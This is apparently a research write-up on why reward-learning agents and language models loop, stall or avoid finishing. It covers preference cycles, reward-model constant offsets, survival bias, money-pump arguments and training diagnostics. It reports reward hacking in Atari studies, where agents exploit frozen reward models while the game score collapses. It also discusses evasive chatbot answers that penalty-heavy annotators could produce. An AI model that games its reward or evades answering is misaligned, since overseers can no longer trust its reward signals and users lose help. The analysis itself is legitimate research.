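Running the experiment with a language model would be harder than in a bandit, because the cycles built from UltraFeedback connect three particular answers to a prompt and the model will usually write something else. A judge would have to extend the cycle to new text, for example by sorting answers into three styles and preferring each style to the next. Wolf and colleagues' procedure could serve as the training loop, with this judge replacing the gold reward model. Its KL weight is only 0.0001, so if PPO reached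 the optimum each round, even a cycle with 51 per cent win probabilities would be unstable in theory. But four rounds would be too few, because they would cover little more than one full turn of the cycle.

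## Why do agents with learned rewards go in circles or refuse to finish?

In the video game Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Pong without showing them the score. The agents learned instead from a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. The rallies became extremely long and repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

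These agents looped within an episode and avoided scoring, but cyclic preferences can't explain this behavior. In this experiment, a program compared the clips and preferred whichever had earned more points in the game, and preferences based on a single number never form a cycle.

Christiano and colleagues argue that an agent's experience changes as it improves, so a reward model trained only on early clips captures only part of the true reward. Beginners at Pong lose almost every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. That would teach a reward model that missing the ball is bad but not that scoring is good. Under such a reward, an agent can do no better than keep the ball in play. When the comparisons continued throughout training, agents matched or came close to agents trained on the real score.

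### Rising learned return, falling score

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried a similar method on nine Atari games, adding demonstrations by an expert player. To test what happens when the reward model stops changing, they also froze the reward model from their most successful run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

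New agents trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside their reward model, even though a finished model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. In the plotted runs for those three games, one per game, learned return went up while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour to which the reward model gave too much reward.

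Ibarz and colleagues think badly timed rewards were part of the problem. Their reward models generally tracked the score better over 1,000 steps than over the 25 steps of a single clip. If a reward model gives reward just before the agent picks up a key, the agent might get more reward by repeatedly approaching the key than by taking it. They found persistent exploitation of this sort only with frozen reward models, because otherwise new comparisons could lower the reward for the behaviour once it became common.

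Their discussion and appendices describe several other agents that stalled or went round in circles, even though the reward model was still learning:

| Game | Behaviour | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | The agent's submarine never resurfaced | Extra time shooting enemies was worth more than the small penalty for the game ending |
| Montezuma's Revenge | The agent became passive | A human annotator marked down deaths, which the game's score does not |
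| Pong and Breakout | The agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose | Annotators cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, and a restart gave an easy hit |
| Games that need exploration | The agent repeated fruitless behaviour | Annotators favoured clips that seemed to explore in a promising direction, which created "reward pits" |

Neither study attributes the behaviours in the table to cyclic preferences. Some were learned from human annotators, whose preferences might have contained cycles, but the explanations in the last column do not depend on cycles.

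### The constant that comparisons leave open

An agent loops when going round pays more than finishing. Whether it does can depend on a number that people's comparisons never determine.

Both studies asked annotators to compare clips of equal length. The reward model scores every step, adds up the scores in each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the two totals. If a clip has 25 steps, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step adds 2.5 to both totals, so the loss doesn't change. Christiano and colleagues noticed that this leaves the overall level of the rewards undetermined, and they shifted the rewards to average zero, which is a reasonable convention but isn't based on the annotators' choices.

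The constant does affect the policy, because some ways of behaving take more steps than others. Consider an agent one step from its goal. Finishing earns a final reward of 5 and ends the episode. Alternatively, the agent can go round a loop that earns 0.1 a step for as long as it likes. With a discount factor of 0.99, each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the same reward one step earlier, so looping for ever is worth

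0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

That is twice the reward for finishing, so the agent loops. Subtracting 0.06 from every step, including the last, reverses the result:

| Subtracted from every step | Value of looping for ever | Value of finishing now | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Loop |
| 0.04 | 6 | 4.96 | Loop |
| 0.06 | 4 | 4.94 | Finish |
| 0.10 | 0 | 4.90 | Finish |

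All four rewards fit equal-length comparisons equally well, so collecting more of these comparisons or testing the reward model on new ones wouldn't help choose between them. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the original loop is worth only 1 and the agent finishes, so two developers could use the same reward model and see opposite behaviour.

Making all episodes equally long can avoid the problem, because the constant then adds the same amount to every policy's total. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both did something similar by hiding the end of each game from the agent, so that play became one continuous episode. They usually replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In Seaquest, that penalty was too small.

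*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks that isolate the problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until its ten steps run out, or enter a third state that ends the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the other, so it should leave as soon as it can. In both tasks, any two clips of equal length are tied, so the comparisons are identical even though the right behaviour is opposite.

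Freire and colleagues ran an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method on both tasks, with 15 random seeds each. The reward model had nothing to learn from, so it kept its random initial values. Some seeds happened to produce expert performance and others did no better than random behaviour.

They also suggest another way an agent could learn to avoid its goal. A reward model's score for a state it has never seen is essentially random, so it is probably lower than the score for a familiar state that is fairly good. If the agent first reaches the goal halfway through training, it may learn to avoid it, and the reward model then gets no clips that could correct the mistake. Freire and colleagues got their most stable results by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time while it gathered clips. This avoidance resembles that of the bandit policy that stopped trying other options,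 and it doesn't require a cycle either.

### Predicting whether an agent will finish

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, found a number that predicts whether an agent will go in circles or refuse to finish. They began with the idea that people judge the decisions in a clip as well as the reward collected in it. Suppose a delivery robot earns −1 for every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards its destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, but most people would prefer the first. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

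If people judge by regret, the reward model learns each action's advantage instead of its reward. The advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for all the others. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. No loop could then earn more than zero. But a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons only approximates the advantages, and here too, comparing clips of equal length can't determine the constant added to every reward. The best action in some states might get +0.2 instead of zero, and a loop through those states would then earn positive reward on every pass.

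Knox and colleagues define a loop as any stretch of behaviour that starts and ends in the same state, and their predictor is the largest total reward of any loop under the reward model. Without discounting, only its sign matters. If the best loop has a positive total, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it forever, so it never finishes. If even the best loop has a negative total, continuing forever would accumulate unlimited negative reward, so the agent finishes by the route with the highest total reward.

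They tested this on 90 gridworlds of at most ten squares each. In 60 of them the right policy was to finish, and in the other 30 it was to keep going for ever. They trained reward models on 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, with clips of one or two steps and with or without noise in the labels, which makes 1,080 runs. In each run they compared a policy that maximised total learned reward over time, as reinforcement learning normally does, with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The constant can't affect the second policy, because adding the same amount to every action's score doesn't change which is highest.

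The two policies performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference went the way Knox and colleagues predicted. In the other two, both policies were close to optimal. By their reasoning, a positive best loop should hurt the reward-maximising policy where the right thing is to finish, and a negative one should hurt it where the right thing is to carry on. (The table that summarises their hypothesis gives the opposite pairing, apparently by mistake.)

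The sign of the best loop's return predicted the direction of a failure very well, but in 93 per cent of runs there was no difference to explain. Much larger tasks have far more loops, so finding the best one would be harder. Knox and colleagues say they don't yet know what makes the best loop's return positive or negative in a particular run. All their preferences came from a simulated judge that gave each clip one regret value, so any loops in these runs arose without a cycle in the preferences.

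Letting clips continue after the episode ends, with steps that always earn zero, partly fixes this. Suppose the episode ends at step 10 in one 25-step clip and doesn't end in another of the same length. Subtracting 0.06 from every step before the end changes the gap between their totals by 0.9, because the first clip has 15 fewer steps to subtract from. Comparing such clips can therefore help determine the constant.

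In 30 larger gridworlds, adding such steps brought the learned value of the best action in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. How much this improved the policies is less clear, because the text and a figure caption differ on which of the two kinds of policy benefited. Knox and colleagues warn that even with this remedy, training often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

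### Survival bias and termination bias

Imitation learning has the same problem, even though it doesn't use preferences. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a network estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert, and the agent gets a higher reward when D is higher. The reward is commonly either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) pointed out that such methods implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. Positive rewards therefore encourage the agent to prolong the episode, while negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early.

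Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these survival bias and termination bias. They show how strong survival bias is even if the network recognises expert actions perfectly, paying 1 for each and 0 for anything else. An agent one action from the goal can finish and earn 1. It can also take a wrong action, recover with an expert one, and repeat this for ever, which with discount factor γ is worth

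γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²).

Looping is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.618. At 0.99 it is worth about 50.

The proposed remedy is a neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like an expert's and negative for those that don't. If wrong actions earn −1 instead of 0, the loop above has a value of about −0.5 and finishing is always better. The table gives percentage success rates on five small navigation tasks. In the empty room and the locked room, the agent can end the episode only by reaching the goal. In the other three, it can also end the episode by failing, for example by opening the wrong door or touching lava.

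| Reward | Empty room | Locked room | Open the red door | Red door, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Same negative amount every step | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With positive rewards, episodes ran until the time limit in every task. The agents in the third row learned nothing from the expert, since every step gave the same negative reward, but they succeeded every time in the empty room because reaching the goal was the only way to end the penalty. A high success rate can therefore come from a bias that happens to suit the task. Each figure comes from only 60 episodes, 20 for each of three seeds, so the gap between neutral and negative rewards is less certain than the failure of positive ones.

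*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* instead proposed learning a reward for the end state too. In Jena and colleagues' version, the agent solved the empty room but opened the red door only 26 per cent of the time. They argue that the method doesn't distinguish well between good and bad endings.

People can also produce survival bias when they rate behaviour directly instead of comparing clips. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes earlier work by Knox and Stone in which 17 per cent of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that played Tetris terribly. If people praise nearly every step, the agent may keep earning praise by cycling through the same states and never reach its goal. Comparisons avoid this bias towards praise, but only because they leave the constant added to each step's reward undetermined.

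### When could a preference cycle pay for a loop?

None of the loops described so far required cyclic preferences. Such preferences could let an agent gain reward by looping, but this depends on whether the reward is assigned to states or to moves between them.

Suppose an agent can move freely between three states, and annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80 per cent of the time. If the reward for a move is the new state's score minus the old state's score, then going from B to A, on to C and back to B earns

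(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) + (*r*(C) − *r*(A)) + (*r*(B) − *r*(C)) = 0.

The scores cancel in the same way around any longer loop. Rewarding the agent with a state's score at every step can't represent the cycle in the preferences either, although the agent may still gain reward by looping because of the constant added to every score.

Designers reward changes in progress partly to prevent loops. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) train agents on long visual tasks divided into subgoals, and reward each change in the share of subgoals completed. An agent that loses a completed subgoal and then regains it gets no net reward. A cumulative reward would instead count a completed subgoal again at every later step. If a task has ten equally weighted subgoals and the agent completes one at step 3 of 20, that subgoal adds 1.8 to the total under the cumulative reward and 0.1 under the difference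 reward. Rewarding differences raised the share of tasks completed in full by 3.2 percentage points over cumulative rewards. That gain is modest, and the rewards came from an automatic checker, so the result isn't evidence about rewards learned from preferences.

Now suppose that the reward for a move comes from a pairwise preference model and equals the log-odds that annotators prefer the new state to the old one. The moves from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B each earn log 4, or about 1.39. One loop earns about 4.16, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever is worth about 139, far more than a final reward of 5. Even if the annotators' preferences were only 52 to 48, looping forever would be worth about 8.

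The total for one trip is Dong and colleagues' sum of log-odds, so only the cyclic part of the preferences pays.

An ordinary reward model could also reward this loop if it scored moves. Suppose annotators watch short clips and prefer moving from B to A over staying at B, moving from A to C over staying at A, and moving from C to B over staying at C. A reward of 1 for each of these moves and 0 for staying fits all three preferences. The preferences don't contradict each other because the reward model doesn't have to rank A, B and C themselves.

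The comparisons still don't determine the constant added to the reward. A reward of 0 for moving and −1 for staying would fit them equally well, so they show that going in circles is better than standing still, but not that it is better than finishing. A pairwise model of the kind Zhang and colleagues use doesn't have this ambiguity, because it always gives a state compared with itself log-odds of zero.

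Real reward models may fall somewhere between scoring states and scoring moves. The Atari reward models of Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues took four consecutive frames as input, which is often enough to show which way something is moving. Such a model could in principle learn to reward an agent for going round in one direction. It is unknown whether this happens in practice, because none of the experiments described so far rewarded an agent for moves between cyclically preferred states. Swamy and colleagues rewarded their simulated robot only for where it ended up.

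### Repetition in language models

A chatbot is less prone to these problems. It usually gets one reward, at the end of its answer, so adding a constant changes the reward equally for short and long answers. It also can't collect reward by moving from answer A to C to B, because it gives one answer and stops. An agent that received a learned reward after each of many tool calls could have both problems.

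Language models do repeat themselves, however. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models that write out long chains of reasoning on competition mathematics problems. It counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens (words or word fragments) appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, was low. Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family. For example, the smaller of two Qwen models looped 76 per cent of the time and the larger 37 per cent.

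OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student, learned from reasoning generated by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. At low temperature, the student looped in 30 per cent of its responses and the teacher in 4 per cent. If the student had copied its teacher perfectly, the two rates would be equal, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. The student's loops are hard to attribute to a reward model, because this kind of training imitates text and doesn't use one.

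Such errors produce loops in a small artificial task. A model walks through a graph and at one junction must pick the correct branch out of five. In the training data, the walker takes the correct branch 70 per cent of the time and goes back to the start 30 per cent of the time. Going back is easy to learn. But if the model can't distinguish the correct branch from the others, it spreads the 70 per cent evenly and gives each branch 14 per cent. Going back is then the most likely single action, so a model that always takes the most likely action goes back every time.

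Pipis and colleagues also found loops in which a model makes progress but keeps making the same mistake. In one example, a model counting eight-digit numbers reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several times. Repetition then reinforces itself, because a model becomes more likely to continue a pattern the longer the pattern has run. Raising the temperature reduces looping, but the smaller models still write much longer answers than their teacher, so the underlying errors remain.

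*Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that loops tend to start when a model's reasoning reaches an impasse, and that the repeated text then dominates the recent context and keeps the loop going. Loops appear in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, and since base models have had no preference training, cyclic preferences are unlikely to be a general cause. *LoopGuard* (2026) also describes repetition as a self-reinforcing state that is hard for a model to leave once its choices have become very predictable.

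Researchers still disagree about what causes the tendency. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanations, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on circuits in the trained network that copy earlier text. The evidence for the first includes an experiment that trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text sorted by how repetitive it was. To establish causes, researchers have had to train their own models, so their experiments cover only a few models. Neither family involves preferences, and none of the causes proposed in these four studies is a preference cycle.

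### Evasive answers

There is less evidence about evasive answers. A limited search found no study that traced them to cyclic preferences or looked for such a link. Ordinary preferences could easily produce them. In Montezuma's Revenge, an annotator who marked down deaths produced a passive agent. Similarly, annotators who penalize mistakes more than they reward good answers might produce an evasive chatbot.

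A cycle's influence would also be hard to recognise from the answers alone. Suppose A, B and C form the 80 per cent cycle, and a fourth answer, "I'd rather not say", beats each of them 55 per cent of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score and the refusal a score 0.2 higher. With a KL weight of 0.1 and a uniform reference, the policy refuses about 71 per cent of the time.

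The scores would be the same if the annotators had no preference among A, B and C. A cycle can therefore encourage evasion by preventing any real answer from scoring higher than the others, but so can a three-way tie.

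## Would an agent that kept its cyclic preferences go round or decline to choose?

The agents described so far learned from scalar rewards, which can't contain a cycle. An agent that chose its actions with a pairwise preference model could keep one. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what such an agent would do, mostly using the money pump, the round of paid swaps that Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe.

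Gustafsson (2022) illustrates the money pump with a job offer in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A candidate has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 (A), and the dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate cares more about rank than about $500, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But they care more about the $1,000 difference between A and C than about rank, so they prefer C to A. The dean will change the contract for a $20 bribe each time. The candidate pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

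A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were its last. It goes round the cycle for as long as the offers continue and the fee is too small to outweigh its preference for the next option.

### Looking ahead

Suppose instead that the candidate knows the dean will offer the three swaps in that order and will stop if they refuse one. They can then work backwards:

1. At the third offer, they would swap B for A, because they prefer A even after the bribe.
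2. Accepting B at the second offer therefore means ending up with A and $60 less. They prefer to keep C, so they refuse.
3. Accepting C at the first offer means ending up with C, which they prefer to A, so they accept.

The candidate pays for one swap they wanted and then stops. They refuse B even though they prefer it to C, because they know what they would do next.

This way out works only if a refusal ends the offers. If the dean makes three offers whatever the candidate says, refusing one only means they end one step further back in the cycle. Since they prefer each step to the one before, they accept all three and lose $60. The same reasoning works for any known number of offers, provided each preference outweighs the fee, so with 300 offers they would go round 100 times. Foresight alone may also fail to stop an AI agent with a fixed time limit from looping, since staying put at one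 step rarely prevents it from moving at the next.

Gustafsson admits that this repeated-offers argument relies on a contentious assumption. The candidate must trust their own later choices to be rational even after they have made an irrational one. Gustafsson therefore prefers a different pump, in which accepting any offer ends the negotiation:

1. The dean offers to end the negotiation for $20 and let the candidate keep A.
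2. If they refuse, the dean offers to swap A for B.
3. If they refuse that too, the dean offers to swap A for C.

At the last offer the candidate would take C. Knowing this, they would take B at the offer before, because they prefer B to C. If they refuse to pay at the start, they will therefore end up with B, and they prefer A with $20 less to B. So they pay $20 for a contract they already had. If their preferences stay the same when every option improves by a penny, a longer version of this pump can cost them over $1,000,000.

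This agent accepts a loss to avoid a choice that it expects to handle badly. It doesn't go round the cycle, and its behavior is closer to avoidance.

### Following a plan

The candidate could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. They would keep A and pay nothing. Remembering past trades can also help, since someone who knows they started with A for free can stop before buying it back.

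Gustafsson excludes both ways out by assuming *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The agent may remember the past, but past choices and plans can't give it a reason to act.

Gustafsson defends the principle by asking what sticking to the plan would involve at the last offer, where the candidate has A and can swap it for C:

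- If they still prefer C, they are acting against their own preference.
- If making the plan changed their preferences, the original ones were a problem after all, as the money-pump argument claims.
- If the plan makes it impossible to accept, the candidate had an extra option at the start that the original problem didn't include.
- If they care about the plan for its own sake, they are giving weight to a decision whose reasons no longer apply.

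Critics find it unrealistic to exclude an agent's past in this way. An agent that can see the whole sequence can also judge it as a whole, and it prefers keeping A for free to paying for it. Under separability, the agent ignores this comparison once the sequence has started.

Gustafsson also considers a more limited defence, in which the candidate refuses any first step that leads to an outcome they would never pick from the full list. "A with $20 less" is such an outcome, because A beats it and everything it beats. This rule stops the candidate from paying at the start, but Gustafsson has a money pump for it too. Suppose an agent holds a lottery ticket with an equal chance of A, B or C. After the draw, someone will offer to replace the result with the option the agent prefers to it, for $2. The agent knows it will accept, so keeping the ticket amounts to an equal chance of A, B or C with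 $2 less. It prefers to pay $1 now to cancel the later offer, so it does, although it could have kept the ticket for free.

We can predict what a trained system will do without settling the hard question of whether rationality requires separability. Gustafsson says the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. A system's behaviour depends on how developers train it. If they compare whole episodes, one that ends with "A with $20 less" loses to one that ends with A, and does no better than A against B or C. Training would therefore discourage paying, but it still couldn't identify a best outcome among A, B and C.

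### What a preference says about an action

The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* questions whether we can infer an agent's actions from its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers C to A and A to B, but can only reach C through B. If it starts at A and can plan, it should move to B, even though it prefers A to B. An arrow from A to B in a preference diagram can therefore mean either that the agent prefers B to A or that it would choose to move from A to B. Inferring one from the other requires assuming that the agent can't plan.

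The post then applies this to the money pump. If A, B and C describe everything the agent cares about, an agent that goes around the cycle and returns to A has lost nothing. If it also cares about money, "A with $10" and "A with $7" are different states, and each trip around the cycle leaves it worse off. An agent that can plan will see this, but its preferences still don't tell it where to stop. According to the post, it may be impossible to define planning over a cycle at all.

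The best objection in the comments is that an agent can't plan for offers it doesn't know are coming. Suppose an agent has a voucher for A that it will use next Monday, and it cares only about what it gets that day. Today someone offers to swap it for a voucher for C, for a small fee. The agent doesn't know of any further offers, so it has no reason to refuse. If similar offers for B and then A follow, it ends up with its original voucher and less money, and gains nothing from the vouchers it held in between. Gustafsson wouldn't count this as a sign of irrationality, because the exploiter knows more than the agent. But for predicting what agents will do, this case seems more relevant than the pumps with known offers, since real agents seldom know all their future options. Memory could still help, because the agent might notice that it is buying back something it used to have.

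Other commenters argue that preferences should apply to whole histories. Someone who enjoys travelling from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back may have no cyclic preference about which city to be in. But if any preference about histories is allowed, almost any behaviour is consistent with some set of preferences.

### Comparing how agents spend their time

The money pump involves a few separate trades. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, study an agent that acts indefinitely and has no scalar reward. They compare two policies by how they spend their time. Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of steps at which one policy is in state s and takes action a, and let x′ be the same for a rival. The average preference margin is

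sum over all pairs of x(s, a) · x′(s′, a′) · M((s, a), (s′, a′)),

where M can be the probability of preferring (s, a) to (s′, a′), minus one half. In other words, pick a random moment from each policy's run and ask which one people would prefer. A policy is optimal if no rival has a positive average margin against it.

Take three states in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with cycle margin *a*, and let the agent move or stay put as it likes. If it spends shares p_A, p_B and p_C of its time in the three states, and a rival spends q_A, q_B and q_C, its average margin is

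*a* · [q_A(p_C − p_B) + q_B(p_A − p_C) + q_C(p_B − p_A)].

If the agent spends a third of its time in each state, every bracket is zero and no rival can beat it. With any other division, at least one bracket is negative, and a rival can win by staying in the corresponding state. Equal time is therefore the only optimal division, just as an equal mixture was the minimax winner for the three annotators' cycle.

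Going round the three states one step at a time achieves this division, so a within-episode loop is a correct solution here. The agent could go round in either direction or pick a state at random at every step. It could also pick one state at random at the start and stay there, because the shares are averages over the policy's random choices. If the margins are unequal, the agent must spend more time in some states than in others. For the unequal cycle in Swamy and colleagues' bandit, an optimal ten-step tour spends five steps in A, three in B and two in C.

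A fee changes which of these policies is best. M compares actions as well as states, so it can include a cost for moving. Suppose that *a* is 0.3 and that moving lowers the margin by 0.01 compared with staying put. The table gives the largest average margin that a rival can achieve against each policy:

| Policy | Moving is free | Moving costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Go round, one step per state | 0 | 0.01 |
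| Pick a state at random at every step | 0 | 0.007 |
| Go round, 100 steps per state | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Pick a state at random once, then stay | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay in A | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Even a fee of 0.01 makes constant looping suboptimal, but a myopic agent would keep paying it because it prefers the next state by much more than that.

The framework can also predict whether an agent finishes its task if we add a state F, "finished", that the agent can't leave. If people prefer F to each of A, B and C, the optimal policy finishes regardless of the cycle. If they prefer each of A, B and C to F, it never finishes. That policy follows people's preferences at each moment, but it may not be what the developers wanted.

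### Memory and experiments

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under this criterion, some policy that looks only at the current state, and may choose at random, does as well as any policy that remembers its whole history. Memory matters in the money pump because the order of trades matters, whereas the average margin depends only on how much of its time the agent spends in each state. The theorem assumes that any fixed, non-random policy eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. This assumption fails when the agent can stay put in every state, but adding a small chance of a reset to a random state restores it without changing the solution for the symmetric cycle.

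The framework was tested on two simulated robots with cyclic preferences. For a walking robot, being tall beats being fast, which beats being stable, which beats being tall. The optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. For a robot arm, the preference is adapted from Swamy and colleagues' Ant task, so that a fingertip position a little further round the circle usually wins, and the optimal policy traces a circle.

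The trained policies moved towards both solutions. As the estimated margin by which the best rival beat them shrank, the walker divided its time more evenly and the fingertip moved in a large circle. The preferences apply at every step, unlike in the Ant task, so circling within an episode can be optimal. The estimates are approximate because they come from training a rival to beat the policy, and a better rival might exist.

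The policies produced during training still may not settle, but the method returns a single policy trained to match their average behaviour over all rounds. It does this using about 490 stored episodes instead of every checkpoint. It also learned faster than Swamy and colleagues' self-play method on both tasks, including when the preferences came from a model fitted to 100,000 comparisons.

### Looping, refusal or balance

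Declining to choose altogether requires the further assumption that an agent may pick only an option that nothing else beats. A cycle then leaves it with no permitted choice, and it might do nothing or keep what it has. Gustafsson uses a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. Under that rule, the agent can pick any of A, B and C. Finding out which rule a trained system would follow requires testing it.

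The predictions depend on how the agent plans and on which options it has:

| Agent | Situation | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Any series of cheap swaps | Goes round and keeps paying |
| Looks ahead, ignores the past | A refusal ends the offers | Makes one swap, then refuses |
| Looks ahead, ignores the past | Offers continue for a known number of rounds | Goes round until they end |
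| Looks ahead, ignores the past | It can pay to end the offers | Pays at once and keeps what it has |
| Doesn't know future offers | Swaps arrive one at a time | Goes round, unless memory stops it |
| Follows a plan | Known offers | Can keep what it has for free |
| Maximises average margin | Symmetric cycle, free movement | Divides its time equally, possibly by looping |

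## How does a cycling policy show in training curves?

During training, developers usually watch the reward model's loss and accuracy, the learned return, the KL divergence from the reference, the entropy and the win rate against a fixed baseline. A policy can cycle without moving most of these curves much. In the 80 per cent cycle, at the settings that gave a 12-round period near the balanced policy, each answer's share swings between about 9 and 67 per cent once the cycle reaches full size.

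### Why the usual curves can miss a cycle

The policy's win rate against a fixed baseline can stay exactly flat even as the policy cycles. If the baseline is the minimax winner, here an equal mixture of A, B and C, every mixture of the three wins half its comparisons against it. A lopsided baseline shows the cycle better. Against a baseline that always answers A, the policy's win rate would swing between about 34 and 66 per cent, rising when C is common and falling when B is common.

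Entropy and KL are nearly constant on a small orbit, because they depend mostly on the policy's distance from the balanced mixture and hardly at all on the direction. Suppose the three shares are 1/3 + ρ·cos θ, 1/3 + ρ·cos(θ − 120°) and 1/3 + ρ·cos(θ + 120°), where θ advances by the same angle each round. For a small ρ, the divergence from a uniform reference is

KL ≈ (9/4) · ρ².

The angle θ has dropped out, so the KL barely changes as the policy cycles. Entropy is ln 3 minus this KL, so it barely changes either. With ρ = 0.05, each share moves between 28 and 38 per cent while the entropy stays at 1.093, to three decimal places. On the full-size orbit, the entropy moves only between about 0.87 and 0.93.

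KL is more useful when the reference is lopsided, since it then rises and falls once per cycle. But if developers replace the reference every round, the logged KL measures only the latest step and looks flat again. With very strong updates, the policy may give A nearly every time, then switch to C, then to B. Its entropy is then close to zero at almost every checkpoint, so the curve can be mistaken for entropy collapse.

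If developers fit a new reward model at each point of the full-size orbit, using comparisons between different answers, the loss stays between about 0.61 and 0.63 and the accuracy between 62 and 73 per cent. This looks like a mediocre but stable reward model.

Testing old reward models on new comparisons is more informative. A reward model fitted when the policy produces A most often ranks C first and B last. Half a cycle later, most comparisons are between B and C, and B usually wins, so the old reward model's accuracy drops to about 37 per cent. After a full cycle, it recovers to 73 per cent. Old reward models also lose accuracy when a policy has changed permanently, but then there is no reason to expect a recovery.

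Learned return is the least useful of these curves. Each new reward model has its own arbitrary zero, so returns from different rounds aren't comparable. Within a round, the return rises whenever the optimiser works, whether the policy is improving, cycling or exploiting a mistake in the reward model.

The table lists the expected pattern for each cause, based on how its mechanism works. No experiment has compared all five.

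| Cause | Reward-model loss and accuracy | Learned return | KL from the starting model | Entropy | Win rate against a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Roughly level; old reward models fail on new data, then recover | Rises within each round | Level, or rises and falls | Level, or near zero with brief peaks | Level if the baseline is balanced, otherwise rises and falls |
| Steady progress | Level, or slightly worse as answers become harder to tell apart | Rises within each round, by less each time | Rises, then levels off | Usually falls slowly | Rises, then levels off |
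| Overoptimisation | Good on old data, worse on new | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Often falls | Rises, then falls |
| Entropy collapse | Loss on new data drifts towards 0.693, as the answers become nearly identical | Levels off | Rises, then levels off | Falls towards zero and stays there | Stays at one level |
| Oversized learning rate | Normal, unless the reward model's own rate is too high | Jumps or crashes between optimiser steps | Jumps suddenly | Erratic | Erratic |

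The duration of the swings helps to separate the first and last rows. When the learning rate is slightly too high, the optimiser overshoots the best setting at each step and lands on the other side, so a full swing can take as few as two optimiser steps. In Chen and colleagues' model, small swings caused by a preference cycle take at least four rounds to complete, and each round contains many optimiser steps.

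Averaging can hide cycles in individual runs. Wolf and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL by pooling all their seeds and averaging the points within each KL range. This is sensible for studying overoptimisation, but a cycling policy produces very different answers at nearly the same KL, so the average would merge them into one point.

### Playing checkpoints against each other

A stronger test is to save the policy after every round and have a judge compare each checkpoint's answers with those of every other checkpoint. We can predict the results for a small regular orbit, where the policy is the balanced mixture plus a deviation of length r that rotates by 360°/T each round, with T being the period.

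1. The balanced mixture ties with every policy, so only the two checkpoints' deviations affect the result.
2. The best reply to a deviation is a quarter turn ahead of it. If an old checkpoint gives too much A, for example, the best reply has more C and less B. The win-rate table therefore turns the old deviation forward by 90 degrees, and it also multiplies its length by √3·*a*.
3. The current policy is 360°·k/T ahead of the checkpoint k rounds back. Its advantage is proportional to the cosine of the angle between its own deviation and the best reply. That angle is 360°·k/T − 90°, and its cosine is the sine of 360°·k/T.

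Putting these together,

win rate against the checkpoint k rounds back = ½ + √3 · *a* · r² · sin(360° · k/T).

With a 12-round period, the policy beats its checkpoints from one to five rounds back, ties with the one from six rounds back, and loses to those from seven to eleven rounds back. It ties again with the checkpoint from twelve rounds back because the two are identical.

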